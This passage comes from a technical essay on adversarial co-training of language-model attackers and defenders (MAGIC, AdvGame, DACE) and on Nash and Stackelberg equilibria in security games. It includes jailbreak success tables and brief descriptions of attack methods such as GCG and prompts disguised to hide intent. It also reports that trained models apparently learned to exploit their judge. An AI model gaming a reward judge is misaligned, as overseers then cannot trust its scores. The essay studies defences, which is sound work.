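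The table lists results for the original model, Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, in that order.

| Model | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Compliance, disguised benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1% / 44.2% / 19.8% | 32.7% / 32.3% / 4.3% | 99.2% / 98.0% / 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.3% / 40.2% / 7.6% | 17.3% / 13.6% / 0.3% | 100% / 99.2% / 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9% / 21.4% / 14.7% | 51.7% / 23.9% / 5.0% | 99.2% / 93.6% / 96.8% |

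MAGIC is much safer than Self-RedTeam on these prompts and loses little compliance, although the Self-RedTeam figures for Llama come from its original evaluation, which used a different judge. But Qwen3Guard, which scored the MAGIC models here, also supplied their training rewards, and GPT-4o found a smaller improvement. On HarmBench's 320 undisguised requests, attack success against the original 7B model was 25.0% according to Qwen3Guard and 25.6% according to GPT-4o. After MAGIC training, the rates were 1.9% and 13.4%, respectively. Wen and colleagues attribute such gaps to GPT-4o's finer scale, although they counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave it the top score. The defender may have partly learned to give answers that Qwen3Guard accepts.

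### Prompts outside the training sample

The theorem covers every prompt, but training corrects answers only to prompts that the attacker sends. Even a prompt that is sent may have almost no influence on training if it is rare. If the attacker sends it once in 10,000 exchanges, always giving an answer that scores −1 instead of +1 lowers the defender's average payoff by only 0.0002. Good behaviour on rare and unsent prompts therefore has to come from generalisation, from what the model learns on other prompts.

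Attacks from other programs test this directly. The table shows the attack success that Wen and colleagues and *DACE* report on HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5 7B. TAP is a branching version of PAIR, and AutoDAN-Turbo keeps a library of strategies that have worked. X-Teaming counts as successful if any of ten multi-turn plans works.

| Attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
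| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% | 17.8% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| X-Teaming | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 79.1% |

Some of the training evidently carries over, but a subgame-perfect defender would have stopped all the single-prompt attacks in the table, since it could always refuse. *CHASE* (2026) found a similar pattern. Over three rounds of co-training, the average harm score on five held-out attacks fell to 0.272, then 0.162, then 0.115. The paper interprets the shrinking gains as convergence, but the final score was still well above zero.

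A stable success rate during training is also weak evidence of equilibrium, because a low rate can result from a weak attacker as well as a strong defender. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, and concluded that the game had gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium. *DACE* suggests instead that the attacker had deteriorated. MAGIC's attacker succeeded 43.9% of the time at step 150 against four models it had not trained with, but only 14.3% at step 300, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. In its last 15 steps, it used only 55 of the 120 possible combinations of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. Wen and colleagues list an early stop at step 200, so the worst of this decline may not have affected their own defender.

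To counter the narrowing, *DACE* gives the attacker a bonus for combinations it has seldom used, and retrains the defender on attacks that worked earlier. Its attacker reached 67.7% against the same four models. Its defender also did better than MAGIC's against every attack in the table. This suggests that wider coverage helps, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the retraining.

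Another option is to reward the attacker for the defender's *regret*, which is the difference between the best reward the defender could get in a situation and the reward it gets. In the two-prompt game, the coin-tossing defender has a regret of 0 on x₁ and 1 on x₂, so the attacker would switch to x₂ and the bad equilibrium would disappear. More generally, a defender that can give the best answer to every prompt can bring its regret to 0 everywhere, so it must do so in any Nash equilibrium of the regret game. It then gives the best answer even to prompts that the attacker doesn't send, as subgame perfection requires.

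This is difficult because the judge would need to know the best possible reward for each prompt. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) study regret when an adversary selects training environments for a reinforcement learning agent. They note that the best possible performance is generally unknown in that setting too.

They also found a case in which regret fails. The agent learned the best action in every environment when each looked different to it. But when several looked the same and required different actions, some regret was unavoidable, and the adversary kept choosing the environments where that regret was largest. In one experiment, the agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64, and the adversary could hide which one it was, which made the stakes ten times higher. The adversary hid the answer almost every time, so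 the agent got too little practice to do well even when it could see the correct lever. Beukman and colleagues fix the agent's behaviour in the environments the adversary has already chosen, then start a new game over the remaining environments that the agent can distinguish from those. This solved the lever problem, but covering every environment could take as many rounds as there are environments.

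### An unconstrained defender has no strategic problem

The proof of MAGIC's theorem does not use the attacker's half of the equilibrium. A developer that could set the answer to each prompt independently would not need game theory, because it would choose the best answer to every prompt regardless of the attacker.

Paulus and colleagues notice this in deriving their own method, AdvGame. They write c for whether a seed is harmful or benign and s for the seed itself, and they penalise the defender for drifting from a reference model π_ref. The best defender is then

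π*(y|c, s, x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r_D(c, s, x, y)/β) / Z(c, s, x),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The attacker's policy ρ does not appear. As the paper puts it, the defender's problem is independent of ρ and "decouples over x", meaning that it splits into a separate problem for each prompt.

In the two-check game, the service has to weigh A against B only because it can run just one check and can't tell which family an attack belongs to. It would lose nothing if it could run both checks, or if it could identify the family and run the matching check. Security games involve the same trade-off because patrols are scarce. Since the service can't tell the attacks apart, an incoming attack doesn't open a subgame, so subgame perfection adds nothing to Nash equilibrium and c is still 3/4. The numbers would be the same if c were the share of a fixed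 training budget that a developer spent on family A, provided that losses fell in proportion to spending.

Model capacity is another scarce resource, because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights. Suppose a small model can't separate x₁ from x₂ and must either refuse both or help with both. Refusing is best on x₁ and helping is best on x₂, so no available policy is best on every prompt. This restricted game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the theorem holds only vacuously. The model's best policy now depends on the mix of harmful and benign requests, as with the indistinguishable prompts in Self-RedTeam.

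Even a very large model can't always read a user's intent. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that the defender sees only x and has to infer c and s. The best answer to a prompt can therefore depend on how the attacker writes prompts. Suppose half of all seeds are harmful, and an attacker turns 60% of the harmful seeds and 20% of the benign ones into the same prompt. That prompt then has a 75% chance of being harmful. Under MAGIC's rewards, refusing it earns 1.25 on average, while helping in a way that the judge accepts earns 0.75. If another attacker reverses the two percentages, refusing earns 0.75 and helping earns 1.25, so helping becomes the better answer to the same prompt.

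Prompts that conceal their intent don't open proper subgames either. For such cases, game theorists use *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each player acts on a belief about what it can't see. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine a belief about the intent behind a prompt that nobody sends, and weaker versions of the concept allow any belief there. Stricter versions assume that players occasionally make every possible move by mistake. AdvGame's penalty has a similar effect, because it keeps the attacker's probability of sending any prompt that the reference model could write above zero. But with β = 0.1, the value that Paulus and colleagues use, lowering a prompt's expected reward by 1 makes it about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times rarer. Wen and colleagues set their corresponding penalty to zero.

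The trade-off between refusing and helping is especially hard for dual-use requests, such as biology questions that both a student and a poisoner might ask. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) observes that it's often impossible to tell from the text which of them is asking. It proposes training models to give as much help as would be safe whatever the user's intent, for example a general explanation without the dangerous details. This eases the trade-off, but legitimate users who need those details still don't get them.

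MAGIC's ablations suggest that the adaptive attacker matters for this trade-off. When Wen and colleagues removed the attacker and trained the 7B defender on plain requests, attack success on WildJailbreak was 12.7% in one table and 2.4% in another, compared with 19.8% for MAGIC. But the model complied with only 49.6% of disguised benign prompts, compared with 96.8% for MAGIC. With a frozen attacker, attack success was 12.7% and compliance was 91.6%, but compliance with XSTest's plainly worded benign prompts was 81.2%, compared with 94.5% for MAGIC. The full game therefore produced more unsafe answers on WildJailbreak than either simpler method, but it was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which the theorem does not address.

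The proof of MAGIC's equilibrium theorem works for any attacker. In a theorem like this, "equilibrium" means only that the defender already gives the best available answer to every prompt, and all the difficulty lies in training a model to do that. A theorem about a real defender would have to include the limits on its weights, its training and what it can infer from a prompt. Such a theorem might guarantee only a bound on the losses, like the 0.75 in the two-check game, rather than the absence of unsafe answers.

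## Nash equilibrium when the two sides want different things

In the zero-sum version of the two-check game, the attacker gains exactly what the developer loses. Few real attackers aim to maximize the developer's loss. Someone who wants a working phishing email gets nothing from the developer's embarrassment, and may skip a more damaging attack because it takes longer to write. Physical security is similar. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* cites research on terrorism in which the attacker's payoff depends on the cost of mounting the attack and the propaganda value of the target, which may matter little to the defender.

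The developer also has losses that benefit nobody. If a model refuses a student's harmless chemistry question, the student and the developer are both worse off, but a person seeking a poison recipe gains nothing. A zero-sum game can count this loss only by giving the attacker an equal gain, which fits an attacker who wants to make the model less useful better than one who wants harmful answers from it.

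Several co-training systems are already slightly general-sum. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, give the attacker extra rewards for the quality of its prompts, with no counterpart for the defender. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the defender also trains on pairs of replies to harmless requests, where it should prefer an ordinary answer to a refusal, but the attacker's reward doesn't cover harmless requests.

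In a general-sum game, (ρ*, π*) is a Nash equilibrium if

- U_D(ρ*, π) ≤ U_D(ρ*, π*) for every defender π, and
- U_A(ρ, π*) ≤ U_A(ρ*, π*) for every attacker ρ.

The second condition now concerns the attacker's own reward, so ρ* need not be the worst attacker for π*. The worst-case guarantee in the zero-sum game depended on ρ* being the worst attacker.

### An attacker who values both families equally

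Suppose the attacker in the two-check game gains 1 from any attack that gets through, whichever family it belongs to. An A attack gets through with probability 1 − c and a B attack with probability c, so the attacker will mix the two only if c = 1/2. The developer's losses haven't changed. As before, the service will mix its checks only if 1 − q = 3q, so the attacker sends A with probability q = 1/4. The expected loss is

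3 × 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.75.

This is the only equilibrium, and the developer's loss is 0.75, the same as in the zero-sum game. There, c = 3/4 limited the loss to 0.75 whatever the attacker did, but c = 1/2 does not. The attacker is indifferent between the families, so it could send only A, and the developer would then lose 1.5.

The maximin or *security strategy* is still c = 3/4, because it depends only on the developer's losses. The average loss is then 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 from an A attack and 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 from a B attack, so no attacker can push it higher, whatever its goals. The equilibrium strategy achieves the same average loss only against one particular attacker.

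The two losses match because the attacker's equilibrium mix is still q = 1/4, against which every value of c loses 0.75. Pruzhansky (2013), in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games*, reports the same match under fairly general conditions when every action has positive probability at equilibrium. Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, discusses a two-by-two game from Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler with this pattern. The first player gets 2/3 at the only equilibrium, but a different strategy guarantees the same payoff, and Sorin sees no strong argument for the equilibrium strategy if the game is played once. Aumann wrote of such games that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies", as quoted in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026).

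One advantage of the equilibrium strategy is that it limits the number of successful attacks. At c = 1/2, half of all attacks succeed, whatever the attacker sends. At c = 3/4, an attacker who values both families equally will send only B and succeed 75% of the time, though the developer loses just 1 per success. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves more generally that, in its class of games, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. A developer that judges its model by attack success rate, counting every success equally, is therefore minimising the attacker's payoff rather than its own losses.

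Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that a maximin player needs to know only its own payoffs, whereas Nash reasoning also requires the opponent's. If preparing each A attack reduced the attacker's payoff by 0.2, for example, the attacker would be indifferent when 1 − c − 0.2 = c, so the equilibrium would move to c = 0.4. The developer's worst case would rise to 1.8 because of a payoff change that it probably couldn't observe.

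### Different rewards for the same contest

A developer may have a reason to give the two players different rewards even if their aims are opposed. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) makes this case for image classifiers, where the attacker slightly changes a picture's pixels and the classifier tries to label it correctly anyway. The contest is zero-sum, since the label is either right or wrong. But an error count jumps between 0 and 1, which gives training no slope to follow. The standard method substitutes a smooth quantity, the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. The classifier tries to lower this loss and the attacker to raise it.

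The substitute, cross-entropy, works for the classifier because it is an upper bound on the error, so minimising it limits the errors. But maximising it can mislead the attacker. Suppose there are ten possible labels and the attacker can make one of two changes. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the correct label 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51. The classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first change and fails to cause an error.

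Robey and colleagues keep cross-entropy as the classifier's objective but have the attacker maximise the *margin*, the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The margin is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ordinary adversarial training reached 46.7% accuracy under a ten-step attack at its best point but fell to 39.9% by the end of training. Separate objectives prevented most of this decline without raising the peak, with accuracy of 45.7% at its best and 45.4% at the end.

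*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) had earlier used a general-sum game for spam filtering because the two sides have different aims. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam without losing legitimate messages. By contrast, when only the training rewards differ, as in the classifier example, the defender should still plan for the worst-case opponent.

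### How AdvGame rewards its two models

Paulus and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders of language models have different aims, but their case for AdvGame's particular rewards is mostly about training. The attacker and defender are separate models. Each training step starts from a plainly worded harmful or benign seed and has five stages:

1. The attacker rewrites the seed as two different prompts.
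2. A judge checks whether each prompt keeps the seed's intent. An unfaithful prompt automatically loses to a faithful one.
3. The defender writes two answers to each faithful prompt, without seeing the seed.
4. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt. For a benign seed, this is the more helpful one. For a harmful seed, it is the better *deflection*, an answer that engages with the user and offers safe, related information but withholds what the user asked for.
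5. The judge compares the two prompts by looking at the winning answer to each, with the criteria swapped. For a harmful seed, the better prompt is the one that drew more help. For a benign seed, it is the one that drew more deflection.

The attacker succeeds by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. Using the winning answers in stage 5 means the attacker practises against a slightly better defender than the current one.

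The simpler choice would have been to negate the defender's reward, as Self-RedTeam does. Paulus and colleagues object that this makes the attacker's task too easy, because it could win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. Their judge's instructions for harmful seeds do give unreadable answers the same low scores as answers that simply comply. With illustrative scores out of 10, the rewards for a harmful seed might be:

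| Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if negated | Attacker's reward if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the crime | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Deflects to safe information | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Negating the defender's reward gives the attacker the same reward for gibberish as for real help with the crime, while swapping gives it no more than a failed attack would. If the defender only ever helped or deflected, the swapped rewards would always sum to 9, and the game would be zero-sum apart from a constant. AdvGame therefore departs from zero-sum mainly in how it treats answers that neither help nor deflect.

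The gibberish argument is about learning, since a defender at an exact equilibrium wouldn't write gibberish when it could get a higher reward by deflecting. AdvGame's attacker also has no reason to look for prompts that reduce a model to nonsense. This is a drawback, because such prompts expose a real fault that someone could use to disable a service.

### The claim of a unique equilibrium

Let s stand for a seed together with its label, harmful or benign. The attacker and defender solve two coupled problems:

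max_ρ E[r_A(s, x, y) − β log(ρ(x|s) / ρ_ref(x|s))]

max_π E[r_D(s, x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

The second term in each problem penalizes drift from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The problems are coupled because each model's reward depends on the other's output.

The judge makes comparisons instead of assigning values to r_A and r_D. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models compare two answers more reliably than they score one. They assume that answer y beats y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r_D(y′) − r_D(y))), so an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons. Training makes each winner more likely relative to the loser, without needing to compute the rewards.

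This game is claimed to have exactly one Nash equilibrium. The argument treats the defender's problem as a separate one for each prompt, independent of the attacker. The penalty makes each problem strongly concave, with a single maximum, so there is one best defender π*. Once π* is fixed, the attacker's problem splits by seed and also has a single maximum, which gives one best attacker ρ*.

The argument needs three assumptions. The policies must be *tabular*, meaning that training can set the probability of every output separately, whereas a real model's outputs all depend on the same weights. The penalty must be positive, because otherwise any mix of two equally good answers would be optimal for the defender. The best defender must also have access to the seed, which the trained defender never receives.

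The last assumption matters most, because AdvGame's attacker tries to make harmful and benign seeds look alike. When both lead to the same prompt, the defender's best answer depends on how often the attacker sends that prompt for each kind of seed, as with MAGIC, so the defender's problem isn't independent of the attacker. The real game may still have a unique equilibrium, but the argument doesn't prove it. A unique equilibrium wouldn't make the defender safe either, because the penalty leaves some probability on every unsafe answer the reference model could give.

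### Results for Qwen and Llama

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on seeds from WildJailbreak. The ordinary Llama model refused to write attacks, so its attacker was a version with the safety guardrails removed. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, scored the safety benchmarks. Each cell of the table lists the original model, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, in that order. Lower is better in the first six rows, which give attack success, and higher is better in the rest.

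| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ready-made attacks | 31.6% / 16.8% / 4.7% | 25.0% / 14.9% / 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% / 41.1% / 8.5% | 58.6% / 11.5% / 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% / 36.3% / 10.3% | 49.3% / 32.3% / 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% / 37.2% / 7.2% | 42.5% / 23.7% / 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% / 40.3% / 10.0% | 49.0% / 34.5% / 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% / 23.4% / 25.3% | 42.8% / 25.3% / 24.4% |
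| Compliance, disguised benign prompts | 100% / 98.4% / 94.4% | 98.8% / 72.8% / 69.9% |
| Compliance, XSTest | 82.4% / 82.8% / 81.2% | 84.4% / 75.6% / 88.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.8 / 71.9 / 71.8 | 69.3 / 64.8 / 69.1 |
| ArenaHard (quality of open-ended answers) | 55.5 / 52.2 / 61.3 | 33.6 / 13.6 / 41.0 |

Qwen trained with AdvGame is much safer than Qwen trained with Self-RedTeam on nearly every test, with a small loss of compliance and better open-ended answers. PAIR and TAP adapt to the trained model, so the low attack success rates against them are stronger evidence than the scores on fixed prompts. The exception is GCG, against which AdvGame's defender does no better than Self-RedTeam's. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for strings that defeat it, and these are often unreadable, while AdvGame's attacker stays close to ordinary language.

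The Llama results are mixed. The trained model refuses or deflects almost a third of benign prompts that are disguised to look harmful, and it remains weak against DAN's personas. Paulus and colleagues attribute the lost compliance to a weaker attacker, which couldn't write enough convincing prompts of this disguised kind. They also tested three other defences, all built on the slightly older Llama 3 8B, and each failed on at most 1% of DAN prompts. But LifelongSA, the most resistant of the three overall, complied with only 11.2% of the disguised benign prompts and scored 4.4 on ArenaHard.

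The ablations, all on Qwen, suggest that the game itself accounts for only part of the improvement:

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Current models write the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
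| Group relative policy optimisation | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

Freezing the attacker's skill doubled attack success on WildJailbreak but barely changed it on HarmBench. Scoring answers separately did more damage, even though training rewards looked better, which suggests that the models had learned to exploit the judge. The largest loss came from removing the running average of each model's recent weights, which the full method uses to generate training prompts and answers. This averaging seems to keep training stable, but it made the version with group relative policy optimisation much worse.

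That version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, and it did better on all three tests. But it also uses separate models and a different judge. No experiment negates the attacker's reward while keeping everything else the same, so the results don't show whether swapping the rewards helped.

### Several equilibria and no worst-case floor

Without assumptions like AdvGame's, a general-sum game can have several equilibria that differ in how much the developer loses. Suppose the attacker in the two-check game gains 1 from a successful B attack and nothing from A. The service checks only for B at every equilibrium, so c = 0. The attacker then gains nothing from either family, so it is indifferent between them and may send A with any probability q up to 1/4. Above that, the service would switch to checking for A. The developer's loss is 3q, so it ranges from 0 to 0.75 across these equilibria.

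The developer at least knows what to do in this example, since c is the same at every equilibrium. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves that equilibria in its class of games are *interchangeable*, meaning that if each side picks its strategy from a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium. The proof covers attackers who choose a single target, and many of the paper's results fail when the attacker can hit several at once.

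General-sum games outside this class may not have the property. For example, suppose an advertiser plants notices in web pages, using one of two formats, and a developer trains an agent to recognise one format as advertising. If the formats match, the agent labels the notice and finishes its task, and both sides get 1. Otherwise, the agent mistakes the notice for an attack and halts, and both get 0. Each matching pair is an equilibrium, but if the developer plays its part of one and the advertiser plays its part of the other, both get 0. Either could have guaranteed itself an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin to choose its format. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that mismatched equilibria can leave both players below their security levels in this way. They also construct games in which two maximin players both do better than they would at any Nash equilibrium.

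Brückner and colleagues argue that it is rational to expect an opponent to play a Nash equilibrium only if both sides move simultaneously, know each other's costs and possible actions, and act rationally, and the equilibrium is unique. Few of these conditions hold for a released language model. Attackers can probe the model before they choose a prompt, and the developer doesn't know who they are or what they want.

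Even a unique equilibrium does not guarantee the developer a minimum result against an attacker with other aims. At c = 0, the developer loses 3 per attack if the attacker wants A after all. AdvGame's defender is similarly vulnerable to attackers its training partner never imitated, including those who use unreadable strings or only want the model to break down. With a security strategy, these failures would count as losses whatever the attacker's motive, provided the developer had included such attacks in the game. Brückner and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic. If the attacker sends only B, the developer loses 0.75 per attack at c = 3/4 and nothing at c = 0.

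## Strong Stackelberg equilibrium: the defender commits first

Nash equilibrium is a poor description of the period after a release, when attackers can study the model before they choose a prompt. *Strong Stackelberg equilibrium* fits this order of events better. The defender leads by committing to a policy π, and the attacker sees π and answers with a policy g(π). In the notation used so far, the definition in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* has three conditions:

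- For every π that the developer could choose, g(π) maximises the attacker's reward U_A(ρ, π).
- If several responses are equally good for the attacker, g(π) is the one that is best for the defender.
- π* maximises U_D(g(π), π) over all π.

A Nash equilibrium compares π* with other defenders while holding the attacker fixed. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker responds to each alternative defender, so the developer can choose a policy partly to steer the attacker towards a less harmful response.

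The same paper gives a small example. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and the leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays Top, which gives it 1 more than Bottom in either column. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so the leader gets 1 at the only Nash equilibrium. If the leader instead commits to an even mix of Top and Bottom, the follower gets 0.5 on average from either Left or Right. The tie-break rule selects Right, and the leader averages 2.5. A leader who doesn't trust the tie-break can play Bottom 51% of the time. The follower then strictly prefers Right, and the leader still averages 2.49.

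The leader gains by sometimes playing a row that is worse for it in both columns. This works only if the leader keeps its commitment. Once the follower has chosen Right, the leader would rather play Top every time and get 3, and a follower who expected that would go back to Left.

### The value of commitment

The leader gains a lot in this example, and von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that committing optimally never gives the leader less than a Nash equilibrium does. In any Nash equilibrium (ρ*, π*), the attacker's policy ρ* mixes only among best responses to π*. If the leader commits to π*, the attacker picks the best response that most favours the leader, under the favourable tie-break, and this is at least as good for the leader as ρ*. The leader therefore gets at least its Nash payoff, and some other commitment may give it more.

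The result also covers *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player its own, and neither player gains by disobeying. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) gives a short argument. The leader's best correlated equilibrium maximises its payoff under two sets of constraints, one that keeps the follower obedient and one that keeps the leader obedient. A leader who can commit doesn't need the second set, and removing constraints can't lower the maximum. Without them, the leader commits to a joint plan and recommends an action to the follower. This problem always has an optimal solution in which the recommendation never varies, so the leader is in effect committing to an ordinary mixed strategy.

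The leader must be able to commit to a mixed strategy, as in the zero-sum game. Without the tie-break, the leader's payoff could fall anywhere in a range, although von Stengel and Zamir show that this range still compares well with the range of Nash payoffs. They also found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, which could matter when rival developers respond to one another's releases.

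### Commitment in the two-check game

The attacker from the previous section, who gains 1 from any attack that gets through, is now the follower. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* describes a method for finding the leader's best commitment. For each possible response, the method finds the leader's best commitment among those that make that response optimal for the follower. It then selects whichever of these commitments is best for the leader.

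- The attacker sends A if 1 − c ≥ c, so c can be at most 1/2. The developer loses 3(1 − c), which is smallest at c = 1/2, where it is 1.5.
- The attacker sends B if c ≥ 1 − c, so c must be at least 1/2. The developer loses c, which is smallest at c = 1/2, where it is 0.5.

The developer prefers to face B, so the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is c = 1/2 with a loss of 0.5. In practice the developer would set c slightly higher. At c = 0.51, B attacks succeed 51% of the time and A attacks 49%, so the attacker chooses B regardless of the tie-breaking rule, and the loss is 0.51.

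The tie-break makes the problem well defined. If the attacker resolved ties the other way, the defender's loss at c = 1/2 would be 1.5. The defender could improve on any c above 1/2 by moving closer to 1/2, so no choice would be best.

The Nash equilibrium of this game also has c = 1/2, but its loss is 0.75, because the attacker has to send A a quarter of the time for randomising to be a best response for the service. A committed service randomises regardless, so the attacker can send only B. Commitment therefore cuts the developer's loss by a third with almost no change in its behaviour. A developer that tracked only the attack success rate would miss the improvement, since about half of all attacks succeed either way.

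The saving is sensitive to small changes in c in one direction. At c = 0.49, the attacker switches to A and the loss jumps to 1.53. Misjudging the attacker's aims can have the same effect, which robust strategies are designed to address.

### When a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy

The developer often won't know whether a given attacker has studied the model. This hardly matters in the two-check game, because the Nash and Stackelberg values of c are the same. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* identifies a class of games in which they always coincide.

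In these games, a defender has a few resources, such as patrols, to protect a set of targets, and an attacker picks one target. Protecting a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The group of targets that a resource covers together is called its *schedule*. The theorem requires that *subsets of schedules are schedules*, meaning that a resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it. Under this condition, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. Airport checkpoints, which the ARMOR system schedules in Los Angeles, meet the condition because each covers one place. The air marshals whom the IRIS system assigns to flights don't, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back.

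The two-check game also meets the condition, since each check covers a single family. Suppose an attacker has studied the service with probability p. The paper proves that a strategy that is both Stackelberg and Nash remains an equilibrium strategy for every p. At c = 1/2, informed attackers send B and uninformed attackers send A a quarter of the time, so the loss is 0.5p + 0.75(1 − p), or 0.6 if 60% of attackers are informed.

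The condition fails, for example, in a game with four targets and one patrol, which covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| Target | Defender's payoff, covered / uncovered | Attacker's payoff, covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The attacker never wants target 3 or 4. If both sides move at once, the patrol therefore always covers targets 1 and 2, the attacker hits target 2, and the defender gets −2. A defender who commits first does better by sending the patrol to targets 3 and 4 half the time. Targets 1 and 2 are then each worth 3.5 to the attacker, who breaks the tie by hitting target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. The patrols to targets 3 and 4 make target 1 attractive enough to draw the attack away from target 2. If the patrol could cover target 2 alone, the defender wouldn't need them.

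A language model's defences probably come in bundles like these, since all its answers share the same weights, so there is little reason to expect the theorem to apply to it.

The equivalence also fails when an attacker can hit several targets at once, even if each resource covers only one. Suppose the defender has one guard and the attacker can attack two of three targets, one sensitive and two ordinary. The defender loses 10 from an attack on the sensitive target if it is guarded and 11 if it is not. For each ordinary target, the defender loses 0 if it is guarded and 3 if it is not. The attacker gains 1 from the sensitive target if it is guarded and 3 if it is not, and gains 0 or 2 from an ordinary target under the same conditions.

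If both sides move at once, the defender never guards the sensitive target, because a guard there would reduce the loss by only 1. The attacker always hits that target and one of the ordinary ones, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. If the defender commits first, it guards the sensitive target two-thirds of the time and each ordinary target one-sixth of the time. All three targets are then equally attractive to the attacker, who hits the two ordinary ones, and the defender loses 5 on average. The guard is valuable here mainly as a deterrent, which works only if the attacker sees it.

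Someone who repeatedly tries to get one dangerous recipe resembles the attacker with a single target, while a fraudster who wants a phishing email, a forged invoice and a fake identity is closer to the attacker with several targets.

The paper measured how often the Stackelberg strategy belongs to no Nash equilibrium, using 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When the attacker could hit one target and each schedule covered two or three, this happened in fewer than 6% of games, and the share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew. It was much more common when the attacker could hit two or three targets. Because the payoffs were random, these frequencies are only a rough guide to real contests.

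### When the leader can't steer the attacker

With c = 0.51, a slight adjustment to the leader's strategy makes the preferred response strictly best. The usual defence of the favourable tie-break is that the leader can always do this, but *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that it can't. In one of the paper's examples, a single patrol covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 or target 4.

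| Target | Defender's payoff, covered / uncovered | Attacker's payoff, covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / −1 | −1 / 1 |
| 2 | 100 / 0 | −2 / 2 |
| 3 | 2 / −2 | −3 / 3 |
| 4 | 30 / −3 | −8 / 4 |

Let z be the probability that the patrol covers the first three targets. The attacker expects 1 − 2z from target 1, twice that from target 2 and three times that from target 3. At z = 1/2 all three are worth 0 and target 4 is worth −2. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the attacker then picks target 2, which gives the defender 50. But the attacker prefers target 3 if z is slightly below 1/2 and target 1 if z is slightly above it. No value of z makes target 2 the attacker's only best choice. Near z = 1/2, the defender can guarantee only about 0.

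Guo and colleagues propose the *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium*, which ranks strategies by the result the leader can secure through arbitrarily small adjustments. In this game, the equilibrium is z = 9/14, where targets 1 and 4 tie. A slight increase in z makes the attacker choose target 4, and the defender gets about 8.8.

In their simulations of ten settings with 400 to 800 targets, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium overstated the payoff the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of random games. The equilibrium strategy was usually still the best available, since another strategy had a better guarantee in only 4% to 14% of games. Even so, an agency that relies on the overstated payoff may buy too few patrols. If every subset of a schedule is also a schedule, the defender can secure the predicted payoff as long as the attacked target has some coverage, so the small adjustment in the two-check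 game is sound, but this assurance does not extend to a defence that works in bundles.

### What counts as commitment for a released model

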